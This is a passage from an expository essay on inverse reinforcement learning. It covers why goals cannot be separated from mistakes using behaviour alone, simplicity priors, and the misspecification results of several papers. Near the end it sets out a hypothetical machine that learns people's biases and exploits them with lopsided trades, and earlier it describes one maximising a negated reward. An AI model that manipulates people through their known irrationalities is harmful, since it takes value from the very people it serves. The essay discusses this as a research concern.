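The bound limits what a machine can be guaranteed to achieve. It doesn't imply that the machine will usually do badly. If there were good reason to think that few people secretly want the opposite of what they pursue, we could expect the machine to do much better than half. But that reason would have to come from outside the table. Everitt and colleagues don't find their result surprising, and they look for assumptions under which it no longer holds. For example, they suppose that the reward signal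 is known to be correct in some states and is wrong in only a limited number of others. For people, the equivalent would be a set of situations in which behaviour is known to reflect what they want.

### Looking for the simplest explanation

Scientists face a similar problem when infinitely many laws fit their data, and they usually resolve it by preferring simple laws. It would be natural to try the same with planners and reward functions, and Armstrong says in the 2017 essay that he initially thought this might help.

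Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity $K_L(x)$ of an object $x$ is the length of the shortest program, in the computer language $L$, that outputs a description of $x$. Occam's razor becomes a prior that favours pairs with short programs, usually by halving a pair's probability for every extra bit of length. No real computer can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, but Christiano's thought experiment sets such limits aside.

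The biscuit table is too small for this kind of comparison, so suppose that the shortest program for a real person's complete policy is a billion bits long. The argument then has three steps.

1. Any compatible pair contains a recipe for the policy, which is to apply the planner to the reward function. If that instruction takes 100 bits, no compatible pair can have a program much shorter than a billion bits. If one did, adding the instruction would give a program for the policy shorter than the shortest one.
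2. The policy, in turn, contains nearly everything needed for the degenerate pairs. "Ignore the reward and return this policy" is a short addition to the policy's program, and so is "give 1 point for whatever this policy does". Suppose each addition takes 100 bits at most.
3. The degenerate pairs therefore have programs of at most a billion and 100 bits, while the simplest compatible pair has at least a billion minus 100. The degenerate pairs are within 200 bits of the minimum.

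The result depends on these conversions being short, and their length depends on the language. The complexities that any two languages assign to an object differ by at most a fixed number of bits, enough to translate from one language to the other, but that number can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible explanation and every other pair needs a very long program. The razor would then favour the sensible explanation.

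To exclude such tricks, Armstrong and Mindermann call a language $c$-reasonable if none of the conversions adds more than $c$ bits to any pair:

$$\max_{(p,R),\, i}\; \big[ K_L(F_i(p,R)) - K_L(p,R) \big] \le c.$$

Here $F_1$, $F_2$ and $F_3$ convert a pair into the three degenerate pairs for the same policy, and $F_4$ converts a pair into its negation. Applying these conversions to the simplest compatible pair proves in a single step that the degenerate pairs are near the minimum complexity.

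This leaves the choice of $c$ to intuition, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that what makes a language reasonable in general is an old open problem. Still, their condition is modest. In most programming languages, choosing the action with the highest reward takes a loop and a comparison, and changing a sign takes less. A language that needed long programs for these operations but only a short one for human psychology would have an account of human psychology built into it, and whoever chose that language would have supplied the missing assumption.

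Negation is even simpler than the other conversions. Turning $(p, R)$ into $(-p, -R)$ takes two minus signs, and doing it again gives back the original, so the complexities of a pair and its negation differ by at most $c$. An account that gives a person exactly the opposite goals is therefore almost as simple as the correct one, or perhaps slightly simpler.

### Attempts to repair the razor

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, which might seem to favour the degenerate pairs unfairly. The greedy planner finds the best action under $R_\pi$ by checking whether the person would take each action, so with ten actions it computes the person's choice ten times. A measure that also penalised running time might rule out this pair.

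Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures, one that adds the running time to the length of the programs and one that adds the logarithm of the running time. Neither changes the result for the indifferent pair, since a planner that ignores the reward function takes no longer to run than the policy itself. For the greedy pair, they let the planner read the source code of the reward function. A planner that recognises code of the form "run this policy and give 1 point for a match" can skip the comparisons and run the policy once. The same shortcut works for the anti-greedy pair. They only sketch the proof, but the result for the indifferent pair doesn't depend on this shortcut.

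Limiting the complexity of just one component doesn't help either, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the greedy pair has one of the simplest planners. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would admit mixtures that treat some situations as the indifferent pair does and others as the greedy pair does. For the office worker, one such mixture combines the planner $p^*$ with a reward function that gives 1 point for leaving the biscuits in the cupboard and 0 for everything else. It fits the table and differs from the sensible explanation only in the reward for leaving the biscuits on the desk, but it implies that eating at the desk isn't a mistake.

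Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that simplicity "of any form" doesn't seem sufficient, but that is a judgement about the measures they tried. Shah, who republished Armstrong's 2017 essay in *Value Learning*, was more careful, noting that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to every method machine learning uses to favour simple models. He still took the proof as a sign that those methods would fail too.

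Perhaps a few obvious constraints would rule out the harmful reward functions that a preference for simplicity can't. A commenter on the republished essay described going to the kitchen, picking up a knife and making a sandwich. The commenter could have used the knife on themselves instead, so the example seems enough to reject any reward function that ranks injury above making a sandwich, including the negated ones. More examples would rule out more harmful candidates.

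Armstrong agreed that single candidates are easy to reject, but said that an enormous number of others remain, many of them simpler than the right one. He thought that someone who kept adding examples until only the right candidate was left would be "hand-crafting" the answer. The commenter still thought that simple constraints might be good enough, and sketched a scoring rule based on a large set of examples, which neither of them tested. But the sandwich example already relies on more than the table, because it counts against the negated reward function only if the commenter wasn't making a mistake in the kitchen, which is an assumption about the planner.

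### Whether the sensible explanation is more complex

A pair whose complexity is near the minimum can still be far less probable than the simplest pair. If each extra bit halves a pair's probability, 200 extra bits make it about $10^{60}$ times less probable. So if the sensible explanation were the simplest compatible pair and the degenerate ones were 200 bits longer, the razor would pick the sensible one with near certainty. To show that the razor fails, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible explanation to be well above the minimum.

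They conjecture this but can't prove it, because a proof would need a formal definition of "sensible", and anyone who had that definition would have largely solved the problem already. They call a pair reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about rationality, and they give three reasons to think that any such pair is complex.

One reason is that a complete account of someone's goals and mistakes has to contain so much detail. In a well-known experiment on anchoring, the tendency of irrelevant numbers to influence judgements, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A complete account has to determine how strong this bias is for a particular person, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also determines the size of the mistake in every situation, measured as the regret of the person's action. For the indifferent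 and greedy pairs that regret is always zero, and for the anti-greedy pair it is 1 point at every step, so these pairs contain hardly any information about mistakes.

People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. When Slovic and Tversky asked people about a puzzle that involved choosing between gambles, they disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also affect how people describe their own values. Choosing between sensible accounts of behaviour therefore seems to require information about whoever is judging, in addition to the policy.

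The remaining reason is that people have tried for a very long time to find a simple way to infer goals from behaviour, and have failed. The most explicit proposal, from economists, is to treat choices as rational and infer preferences from them, but it gives the wrong answer whenever somebody fails to get something they wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann call this history indicative but not a proof.

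Armstrong later summarised the case in *Preferences and biases, the information argument* by claiming that a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than their complete policy. A commenter doubted this because behaviour includes much detail unrelated to what anyone wants, which a description in terms of goals normally leaves out. Armstrong replied that "people are always fully rational" also explains all of the behaviour, and more simply than any account that includes biases. The commenter's objection doesn't apply to compatible pairs, because they have to reproduce every detail of the policy. But Armstrong's reply restates the conjecture without supporting it.

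The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, which published three reviews of a draft. In the draft, Armstrong and Mindermann tried to prove that sensible pairs are complex by assuming that the information about biases adds more than a certain number of bits to the policy. One reviewer called this assumption strong and unjustified. The same reviewer complained that the draft put no upper limit on the constant in its theorems, so "close to the simplest" might cover a huge number of pairs, and that the regret bound essentially repeated Everitt and colleagues' theorem. After Armstrong and Mindermann responded, the reviewer found the assumption convincing and raised the paper's score, but still wanted less emphasis on the regret bound. In the final version, the claim that sensible pairs are complex is a conjecture.

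Another reviewer objected that the paper makes strong claims about people without any experiments on them. This objection matters for the conjecture, which is about real people and is supported by a selection of findings from psychology. It doesn't weaken Theorem 1, which holds for every policy, human or not.

### Kokotajlo's reply

In 2019 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that Occam's razor might be sufficient after all, because the sensible pair might be the simplest way to generate a person's policy. Nothing Armstrong and Mindermann prove about degenerate pairs rules this out. A degenerate pair contains the policy. If the shortest program for the policy applies the sensible planner to the sensible reward function, the degenerate pair contains the sensible pair plus a wrapper. Occam's razor would then favour the sensible pair because it is simpler.

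Kokotajlo found that the reasons for the conjecture don't count against this hypothesis. They show that the sensible pair is complex, but any program that reproduces everything a person would do is also complex. They don't show that the sensible pair is more complex than the shortest such program, which is the comparison that matters. The pair also contains information that the policy lacks, but so does every particular way of generating the policy.

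He added that the same reasoning would undermine physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, as Armstrong and Mindermann explain behaviour by combining a planner with a reward function. Degenerate theories are easy to build in physics too, such as one with empty initial conditions and a single law that lists everything that ever happens. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless for finding the laws of nature.

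Armstrong answered that physicists want to predict events, which corresponds to learning a person's policy, and that splitting the policy into goals and mistakes is a further step. He made the same point in an essay, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, with a joke theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity requires. No observation could favour Einstein's theory over this one, but that does no harm because both theories make the same predictions. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also agree on every prediction, but a machine would act very differently depending on which one it maximised. One commenter suggested that a machine might infer that someone drinks coffee by mistake and would rather do without it, or that they avoid heroin by mistake, since they would act as if they wanted it once they had tried it.

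Kokotajlo argued that physicists want more than predictions. They also want to know what would have happened if someone had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet, and a theory whose only law lists the actual events would imply that posting them would have changed nothing. So physicists, too, need the right split between laws and initial conditions, and they rely on simplicity to find it. Armstrong thought that this split is natural in physics but that people's behaviour has no natural division into planner and reward. He doubted that the analogy would bring him and Kokotajlo closer to agreement.

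Armstrong also made a more direct argument. Suppose one compressed file unpacks into a picture, and another unpacks into the same picture plus a second, complicated one. The second file has to be larger, unless the extra picture is easy to work out from the original. A sensible pair yields both the person's policy and a complete record of their mistakes, so it should be longer than a program for the policy alone. Kokotajlo replied that this assumes what is in dispute, because under his hypothesis the record of mistakes is easy to work out from the shortest program for the policy. Armstrong conceded that this was possible, but said that the claim needs support and that the lack of any known simple method is evidence against it.

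Kokotajlo is right that the conjecture remains unproved and that the reasons given for it don't settle the relevant comparison. His hypothesis, however, is the substantial claim that the most compact description of everything people would do consists of a reward function and a planner. Another participant in the discussion said they would be astonished if people had a reward in their heads that drove their behaviour. Kokotajlo didn't believe the hypothesis himself. He expected the simplest account of a human mind to have many components, and he thought people might argue endlessly about which of them a machine should serve and which it should improve on.

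Even if the hypothesis were true, the razor would not reliably distinguish a reward function from its negative. One short program might describe a person as seeking high scores, with pleasures counted as positive, and another might describe the same person as avoiding high scores, with pains counted as positive. The two programs have almost the same length, and which one is shorter may depend on a detail of the programming language. A machine that used the second program's scores as a reward function would try to cause as much pain as possible. Kokotajlo replied to a similar point from Armstrong that any theory in any science has a twisted version in which two changes cancel out, and that the razor still works despite them. In physics, though, choosing the twisted version would not change the predictions. For a person, one modest assumption would be enough to choose between the two programs,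 for example that people get what they want more often than they would by acting at random, but that assumption can't be derived from the table.

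## Assuming or learning a model of human error

Any model of human error will differ somewhat from how people really behave, a mismatch researchers call misspecification. If slightly wrong models led to only slightly wrong goals, researchers could expect the inferred goals to improve as they refined their models. Whether this holds depends largely on which reward functions they can rule out in advance.

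### A procrastinator who cares

Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Each day she can work, which loses her 1 point, or relax, which loses her nothing. If she works, she later receives a reward of $R$ points, minus a tiny amount for every day she delayed. After the ninth day she can no longer get the reward. Alice relaxes for eight days and does the work on the ninth.

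A perfectly rational person would do the work on the first day if the reward were worth the effort, and otherwise would never do it. Steinhardt and Evans first assumed that Alice is noisily rational and used Bayesian IRL to infer both $R$ and the amount of noise. After Alice had relaxed for six days, the model gave a very high probability to $R$ being less than 1, meaning that she doesn't care enough about the paper to write it. When she wrote it on the ninth day, the model attributed her whole record to noise, and the estimate of $R$ returned to roughly where it had started.

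Their second model also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which value drops steeply at first as the delay grows, then more gently. This model never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring.

To see how someone who cares could behave like this, suppose that anything $d$ days away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its value, and that the reward arrives one day after the work. Suppose also that whenever Alice puts the work off, she believes she will do it tomorrow. Ignoring the tiny cost of delay, she works on the last day if $R/(1+k) > 1$, which means $R > 1+k$. On the day before, she compares working now with working tomorrow, and she puts it off if

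$$-\frac{1}{1+k} + \frac{R}{1+2k} \;>\; -1 + \frac{R}{1+k},$$

which simplifies to $R < 1+2k$. She therefore leaves the task until the last day, and then does it, whenever

$$1 + k < R < 1 + 2k.$$

If $k$ is 1, she values the paper at between two and three times the effort of writing it. The noisy-rationality model cannot represent someone who values the paper this much and still reliably puts off writing it.

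An error model has to cover more than errors in planning. Someone who takes a drug widely known to be useless may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different goal. A method that doesn't account for forgetting may infer that someone who keeps losing their passwords wants to reset them. Even deciding what counts as an action requires assumptions about people. If a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, software that labels the blow as an action treats reflexes as evidence of what a person values.

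### When accurate predictions favour the wrong goal

In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. The theory that this person enjoys boring tasks correctly predicts their action on 99% of the days. A theory that includes the real goal could be right every day, but small errors in its account of how the task leads to the goal might bring its accuracy below 99%.

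Scoring theories by probability, as Bayesian IRL does, doesn't remove the danger. Suppose the false theory gives the boring task a probability of 0.99 every day. It then gives the whole record a probability of $0.99^{99} \times 0.01 \approx 0.0037$. A theory that has the right goal but is a little vague about the person's working habits might give each day's actual action a probability of 0.94. The whole record then has a probability of $0.94^{100} \approx 0.0021$, so the false theory still scores higher.

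One could object that real behaviour is richer than this. The way someone studies shows that they are preparing for an exam, so a model that assigns them the right goal should predict the details of their behaviour better. Steinhardt and Evans find the objection reasonable but cite language modelling as a warning. In linguistic theory, sentences have a tree structure, but for a long time the models that predicted the next word best treated text as a simple chain. The tree structure mattered only in cases too rare to affect the models' scores much.

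The false theory fails when circumstances change, because it predicts that the person would carry on with the boring task even if a short cut to the goal opened up. Christiano's table includes the rows with the short cut, so a machine that had the table could reject the theory. When Shah republished the essay, he noted similarly that some of the worries in it are practical and would disappear if we had the entire policy.

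Bob is a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a treatment that works for everyone were available, perhaps because he denies the risks or expects to relapse whatever he does. Steinhardt and Evans think standard IRL would miss his real values even with data from an infinite series of random hypothetical situations. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour accurately across a wide range of situations, including hypothetical ones, but they still expect a machine that assists him not to offer him cigarettes at random moments. People judge such cases from their experience of addiction, which is hard to turn into a formal assumption.

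### Which errors the standard models tolerate

These examples show that misspecification can do harm, but not how much a method can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2023) answered this question exactly for the three most common error models in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their framework, the person has a true reward function $R^*$ and a planner $g$, while the machine assumes a different planner $f$. Given unlimited data, the machine learns a reward function $R_H$ such that $f(R_H) = g(R^*)$.

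They judge $R_H$ by two standards. The weaker one requires $R_H$ and $R^*$ to have the same best policies. The stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters when a machine can't reach the best policy and has to choose among the rest.

| Assumed model | Errors tolerated if only the best policies matter | Errors tolerated if the whole ranking matters |
|---|---|---|
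| Perfect rationality | None | None |
| Noisy rationality | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Wrong value of $\beta$ only |
| Bonus for variety | No simple description | Wrong size of bonus only |

The result for noisy rationality and best policies requires only that the best action be the most likely one in every situation. The person's choices don't have to follow the exponential formula or any other. A commuter who takes the better route on 60% of days, for whatever reason, meets this condition. But many human mistakes are habits rather than occasional slips, and habitual mistakes violate it. Alice relaxes on eight days when working would be better, so her most likely action is the wrong one almost every day.

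None of the three models is robust to an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate found the sensitivity to the discount factor surprising, since researchers usually choose that factor more or less arbitrarily. However, the result uses a standard that requires exactly the right policies, and they presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct answer.

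A year later, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced the all-or-nothing standard with a distance $d$ between reward functions. To calculate it, one removes from each reward function everything that has no effect on how it ranks policies, such as shaping terms and overall scale, and then takes half the remaining distance. Two reward functions that rank policies identically are 0 apart, and two that rank them in opposite orders are 1 apart. Nearly all reward functions are about 0.5 apart. Leaving aside some technical conditions, the assumed model $f$ is $\epsilon$-robust to the real behaviour $g$ if

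$$f(R_1) = g(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; d(R_1, R_2) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for all } R_1, R_2.$$

They prove that if the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, the model isn't $\epsilon$-robust for any $\epsilon$ below 0.5. So in the worst case, the machine may end up no closer to the person's goals than if it had picked a reward function at random. The proof covers all three standard models, and should cover almost any other that discounts the future at a constant rate.

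The coffee drinker from earlier shows how this can happen. At their true discount factor of 0.5, walking to the 10-point café is worth 5 points and staying in is worth 1. Suppose the machine assumes a discount factor of 0.6. It then has to find a reward $r_w$ for the walk and a reward $r_c$ for the café such that

$$r_w + 0.6\, r_c = 5.$$

One solution is $r_c = 60$ and $r_w = -31$, which describes someone who hates walking and adores the café. These rewards fit the person's behaviour perfectly. But at the person's true discount factor, they make the walk worth $-31 + 30 = -1$ point, so a machine that used them to give advice would tell the person to stay in. The problem remains even if the error is only 0.01. If the machine assumes a discount factor of 0.51, rewards of 500 for the café and −250 for the walk also fit perfectly, but at the true discount factor they make the walk worth 0, which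 is still less than staying in.

The example also shows how ruling out some reward functions could avoid the problem. As the error shrinks, only more extreme rewards cause trouble, and a researcher may have good grounds for dismissing a café worth 500 points. Someone who knew that the walk was worth nothing in itself and assumed a discount factor of 0.51 would conclude that the café was worth 9.8 points instead of 10. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis concerns the worst case and that such restrictions could remove the counterexamples. But it is hard to be sure that the true reward function isn't ruled out too.

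Measuring people's patience more carefully won't be enough to give the exact value the theorem requires. Skalse and Abate cite a sizeable literature estimating how fast people discount future rewards, and its estimates vary fairly widely.

Another of their theorems concerns small errors in the observed behaviour. A commuter with $\beta = 1$ who prefers route A by 0.01 points takes it on 50.25% of days, and one who prefers B by the same amount takes A on 49.75% of days. They behave almost identically but have opposite preferences, so the distance between their reward functions is 1. Every error model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward has this weakness. Requiring reward functions to have some minimum size doesn't help, because shaping terms can make a reward function large while leaving the person almost indifferent. This theorem is less worrying than the one about discounting,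 because the distance doesn't reflect how strongly people care, and someone who is almost indifferent between two routes loses very little if a machine picks the wrong one.

### Conditions under which better models give better answers

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether the error in an inferred reward function shrinks as the model of the person improves. They describe the reward function by parameters $\theta$, and the machine chooses the values that make the recorded behaviour most probable. They measure the error in the human model by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the person's policy, which is the average drop in the log probability of the person's actions when the model replaces the true policy.

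Their first, discouraging result applies to any model of the person and any finite record of behaviour in which actions vary continuously. For any tolerance, however small, they construct a person whose policy stays within that tolerance of the model's in every state and for every reward function, but whose true parameters are far from the inferred ones. The squared error is more than half the largest that the range of parameters allows, so it can be arbitrarily large if the range is unlimited.

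In their example, a person picks a number $a$ between 0 and 1 and receives the reward $a^{\theta}(1-a)^{1-\theta}$, which is highest when $a = \theta$. The only recorded choice is 1, so the machine infers that $\theta$ is about 1. In fact $\theta$ is about 0, and the person has a very strong irrational attraction to a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that the person's overall policy hardly differs from the model, but the one recorded choice fell inside it.

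Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in practice, because the person's bias has to fall exactly on the recorded actions. It also depends on having little data. In Christiano's table, choices from such a narrow interval would be a negligible share of the person's behaviour, and the rest would point to the right value of $\theta$.

Their second result is the hopeful one. Let $\theta^*$ be the true parameters, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ the person's real policy and $\tilde\pi$ the model. Under certain assumptions,

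$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\big\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s; \theta^*) \,\|\, \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s; \theta^*)\big) \Big].$$

The right-hand side averages the divergence over the states that the person visits, so errors about states they never enter don't count. The bound is linear in the squared error, so to guarantee an error in the parameters ten times smaller, researchers would need a divergence a hundred times smaller.

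The constant $c$ comes from the main assumption, called strong log-concavity, which both the real policy and the model have to satisfy. Roughly, if raising a reward parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation task can violate this assumption. In a grid of nine squares, going up from the centre is the best move when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

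They also bound the divergence that results from particular biases. If the model assumes a discount factor $\tilde\gamma$ and the person's is $\gamma^*$, the divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\;\big|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*\big|,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward. This goes to zero as the error does, but it can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 point, an assumed discount factor of 0.9 and a true one of 0.8, the limit is 20. A divergence of 20 is compatible with a model that gives the person's invariable choice a probability of about two in a billion. The practical case for optimism therefore depends more on their experiments.

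In one set of experiments, Hong and colleagues simulated a person crossing a small grid to reach a goal worth 3 points while avoiding lava. A nearer square offered 1 point, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. The machine was given everything except the value of the goal. The simulated person either underestimated the chance of a stray move or discounted the future too heavily. In all three grid layouts, small divergences led to small errors in the inferred value. They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. There, the machine had to infer the pad's location.

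Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers started with a model of a nearly optimal player and mixed in more and more of the human policy. As the model became more accurate, the error in the inferred position of the landing pad fell.

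This is evidence that a better model can help, but the setting was easy. The machine had to infer only one number, and the researchers could improve the model by moving it directly towards the right answer only because they already had a policy trained on the players. A psychologist who corrects one bias but leaves another in place has no guarantee of getting closer to the right answer.

Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is false in most real cases, and leave open whether strong log-concavity usually holds. They further object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, which can be misleading. A reward function with very small values is close to its own negative by that measure, although the two rank every pair of policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues had acknowledged these limitations and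 warned that relying on the bound where its assumptions fail could lead to catastrophically bad inferences without anyone noticing.

The two papers' theorems about discounting are compatible, although they appear to conflict, because they rest on different assumptions. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, including the one with a café worth 500 points and a walk worth −250. Hong and colleagues assume that one setting of the parameters fits the data better than any other, which excludes families of reward functions that fit equally well. In their grid, the value of every square except the goal is given, so the machine cannot offset a wrong discount factor with extreme rewards elsewhere. Someone inferring a person's goals in a narrow task may know enough to make this kind of assumption, but it is much harder to justify for everything the person wants.

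### Knowing the kind of bias but not its size

Psychologists often know that people have a particular bias without knowing how strong it is in a given person. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested whether this partial knowledge is useful. They began with the equation that defines the value of an action for a rational person and altered one part of it at a time. They changed the transition probabilities to model people who overestimate their control over events or are too optimistic. They changed the rewards to model people who feel losses more than gains, and changed how future value counts to model several kinds of short-sighted people.

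The people were all simulated because, as Chan and colleagues explain, the experimenter needs to know the true reward function to check an inferred one. Asking real people for their reward functions would mean deciding which biases affect their answers, and an experimenter who decided wrongly would never find out. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem with their human players because the game set the goal.

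Most tests used 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three states had unknown rewards with four possible values each, so there were 64 candidate reward functions. Chan and colleagues calculated the exact posterior and scored it by the probability it gave to the true reward function.

When the machine treated a systematically biased person as noisily rational, it often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. The machine infers that the nearby reward is not much smaller than the distant one, because otherwise a noisily rational person would not head for it. If the machine had kept its prior, it would at least have remained uncertain.

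In many cases, the machine did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength than when it assumed noisy rationality. Chan and colleagues simulated one person who looked only a fixed number of steps ahead and another who discounted the future too steeply. Even when the machine mistook either kind of short-sightedness for the other, it did significantly better than when it assumed noisy rationality.

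This is encouraging, because the right kind of bias is much easier to find than an exact parameter. However, the machine had only 64 candidates to choose from, and it was given the states that carried a reward. As with the grid and the spacecraft, this information about the possible goals limited the damage that a wrong error model could do. This explains the apparent conflict with the theorem that any error in the discount factor can be disastrous.

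Chan and colleagues also found that biased people can reveal more about their goals than rational people do, if the machine has the right error model. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars in much the same way whatever their goals. A driver who planned only three or five steps ahead did the same unless they cared enough about speed, in which case they went off the road to overtake. For the seven-step driver, the average log loss of the machine's posterior was 1.383, almost the same as the 1.386 it would get by giving all four reward functions equal probability. For the three-step driver it was 0.690, which corresponds to giving the true reward function a probability of about one half instead of one quarter.

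So irrationality isn't an obstacle in itself. But Chan and colleagues caution that using the extra information requires a precise model of the person's bias, and most of their results come from small artificial environments.

### Learning the planner along with the goal

If assumed error models are unreliable, a natural alternative is to learn one from data. Rohin Shah, Noah Gundotra, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). They represented the planner as a neural network that takes an environment and a reward function and returns a policy. The network is differentiable, so a computer can calculate how a small change to any input or internal setting would alter the policy. A training procedure can therefore adjust the planner, the reward function or both until the policy matches what the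 person does.

Without further assumptions, this procedure couldn't identify the reward function, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that every reward function fits the behaviour under some planner. Shah and colleagues needed two assumptions. The first is that a person plans in the same way across many similar tasks, so behaviour in one task is evidence of how they plan in another. This isn't enough by itself, because a planner that pursues the opposite of its reward function could also be the same in every task. The second is either that the researcher already knows the reward function in some of the tasks, or that the person is close enough to rational that training can start with a network that plans optimally and adjust it from there.

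If we know some of Alice's rewards, we can estimate $k$ and use it to infer others. Suppose we know that one paper is worth 2.5 points to her, and she writes it on the last day. Under the hyperbolic model above, $1 + k < 2.5 < 1 + 2k$, so $k$ must lie between 0.75 and 1.5. Now she does the same with a second paper, whose value we don't know. If her $k$ hasn't changed, the second paper must be worth between 1.75 and 4 points. That is well over the 1 point she loses by writing it, so her delay no longer suggests that she doesn't care about the paper.

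But both assumptions can fail. Someone may procrastinate over papers but never over holidays. And to know that the first paper is worth 2.5 points, somebody must already have inferred what Alice wants, at least for that paper. An experimenter can set the goal in a board game or a laboratory task, but not in the choices that matter most in a person's life. The alternative assumption, that the person is nearly rational, excludes the planner that pursues the opposite of its goals. But it becomes less plausible as the biases get larger, which is when a learned error model would be most useful.

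Learning the planner could give more accurate rewards than assuming the wrong bias, but Chan and colleagues describe the benefit as very limited. They report that Shah and colleagues blamed the brittleness of the neural network, which planned less reliably than an exact algorithm. Hong and colleagues conclude from these results that learning general biases is difficult without prior knowledge about them. A better network might plan more reliably, but the method would still need the two assumptions to separate the person's goals from their mistakes.

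An intermediate approach is to assume the form of a bias and learn its content. Hong and colleagues cite work by Siddharth Reddy and others on people who act sensibly but have mistaken beliefs about how their actions affect their surroundings. In that work, learning the beliefs made the inferred rewards more accurate. The method still assumes that people's failures come from false beliefs and not from unusual goals.

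A machine that learned how people err could exploit their errors. Suppose it has learned that Alice's $k$ is 1, and it offers her 1 point today in return for 1.5 points tomorrow. The later loss feels like 0.75 points to her, so she accepts, and she loses half a point every time she repeats the bargain. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022), Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman argue that knowing people's irrationalities lets a machine exploit them without offering anything of value in return. They conclude that a machine, however powerful, is more dangerous if it knows people's irrationalities than if it knows their values. They would therefore prefer machines to learn values directly, instead of learning biases first and using them to deduce values from behaviour.

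## Adding evidence and assumptions beyond behaviour

To learn values directly, a machine still needs a way to tell which actions, or which events in a brain, reflect them. Philosophers worked on a version of this problem long before anyone tried to build such a machine. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and nothing else. The task is to work out what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean.

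Lewis gave the interpreter more evidence than Christiano's table contains, because the physical facts include the workings of Karl's brain. He still thought that the interpreter would need constraints on what makes an interpretation a good one, and he proposed six. Two of them bear directly on goals:

- the rationalisation principle, which requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does;
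- the principle of charity, which requires Karl to believe and want roughly what we would in his place, if we had lived his life.

The other four concern language. Karl should generally follow a convention of speaking truthfully, and what he says should normally show what he believes. A simple, uniform set of rules should give the meanings of his sentences. Finally, his beliefs and desires should be the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

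Rationalisation rules out the anti-greedy account of the office worker, in which they fail at everything they want. Charity counts against the greedy account, since few of us would want, for its own sake, to eat the biscuits on a desk but not those in a cupboard. That favours the sensible account, but only because we assume the worker's wants are like ours. If the worker had unusual wants, charity would lead us to attribute more ordinary ones to them.

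The two principles can also conflict. When Karl does something foolish, we can suppose that he has normal desires and made a mistake, or that he has strange desires that gave him good reason to do it. Lewis offered no formula for weighing the principles against each other, but he expected the constraints to settle nearly everything about Karl. He said that if two very different interpretations satisfied all the constraints perfectly, this would show that we hadn't found them all. Researchers in AI alignment have since proposed several constraints that are more specific.

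### Trusting some behaviour more than the rest

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, suggested to Shah that a machine should first learn how people want their lives to go. Dai worried that different experiences might give the same person different values, so the table's rows for every possible life might not describe any single set of wants. Shah answered that the machine could start from the person as they are now, with their memories intact, and consider only lives that continue from there.

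Dai's suggestion narrows down those lives in two stages.

1. The machine learns how the present person would like to live while they work out what they want. They might ask for a safe place to think, other people to talk to, and help with philosophical questions, without anything trying hard to influence them.
2. The machine works out which future lives fit that description, and learns the full utility function from those lives alone.

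The method takes a person's complete policy and produces a utility function. Its normative assumption is that people are not mistaken when they say how they want their lives to go. Shah thought this was better than most models of mistakes, and possibly good enough, but he pointed out that it could be wrong. For instance, people say they want to be free from manipulation, when they might be better off letting an AI argue with them about what they care about. Dai agreed that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his own life to go. He wanted to be free from manipulation only because he didn't know how to let an AI change his mind safely. Shah accepted that the method would therefore miss the true utility function but thought it might come close enough for a great future, though neither he nor Dai offered a way to estimate how close.

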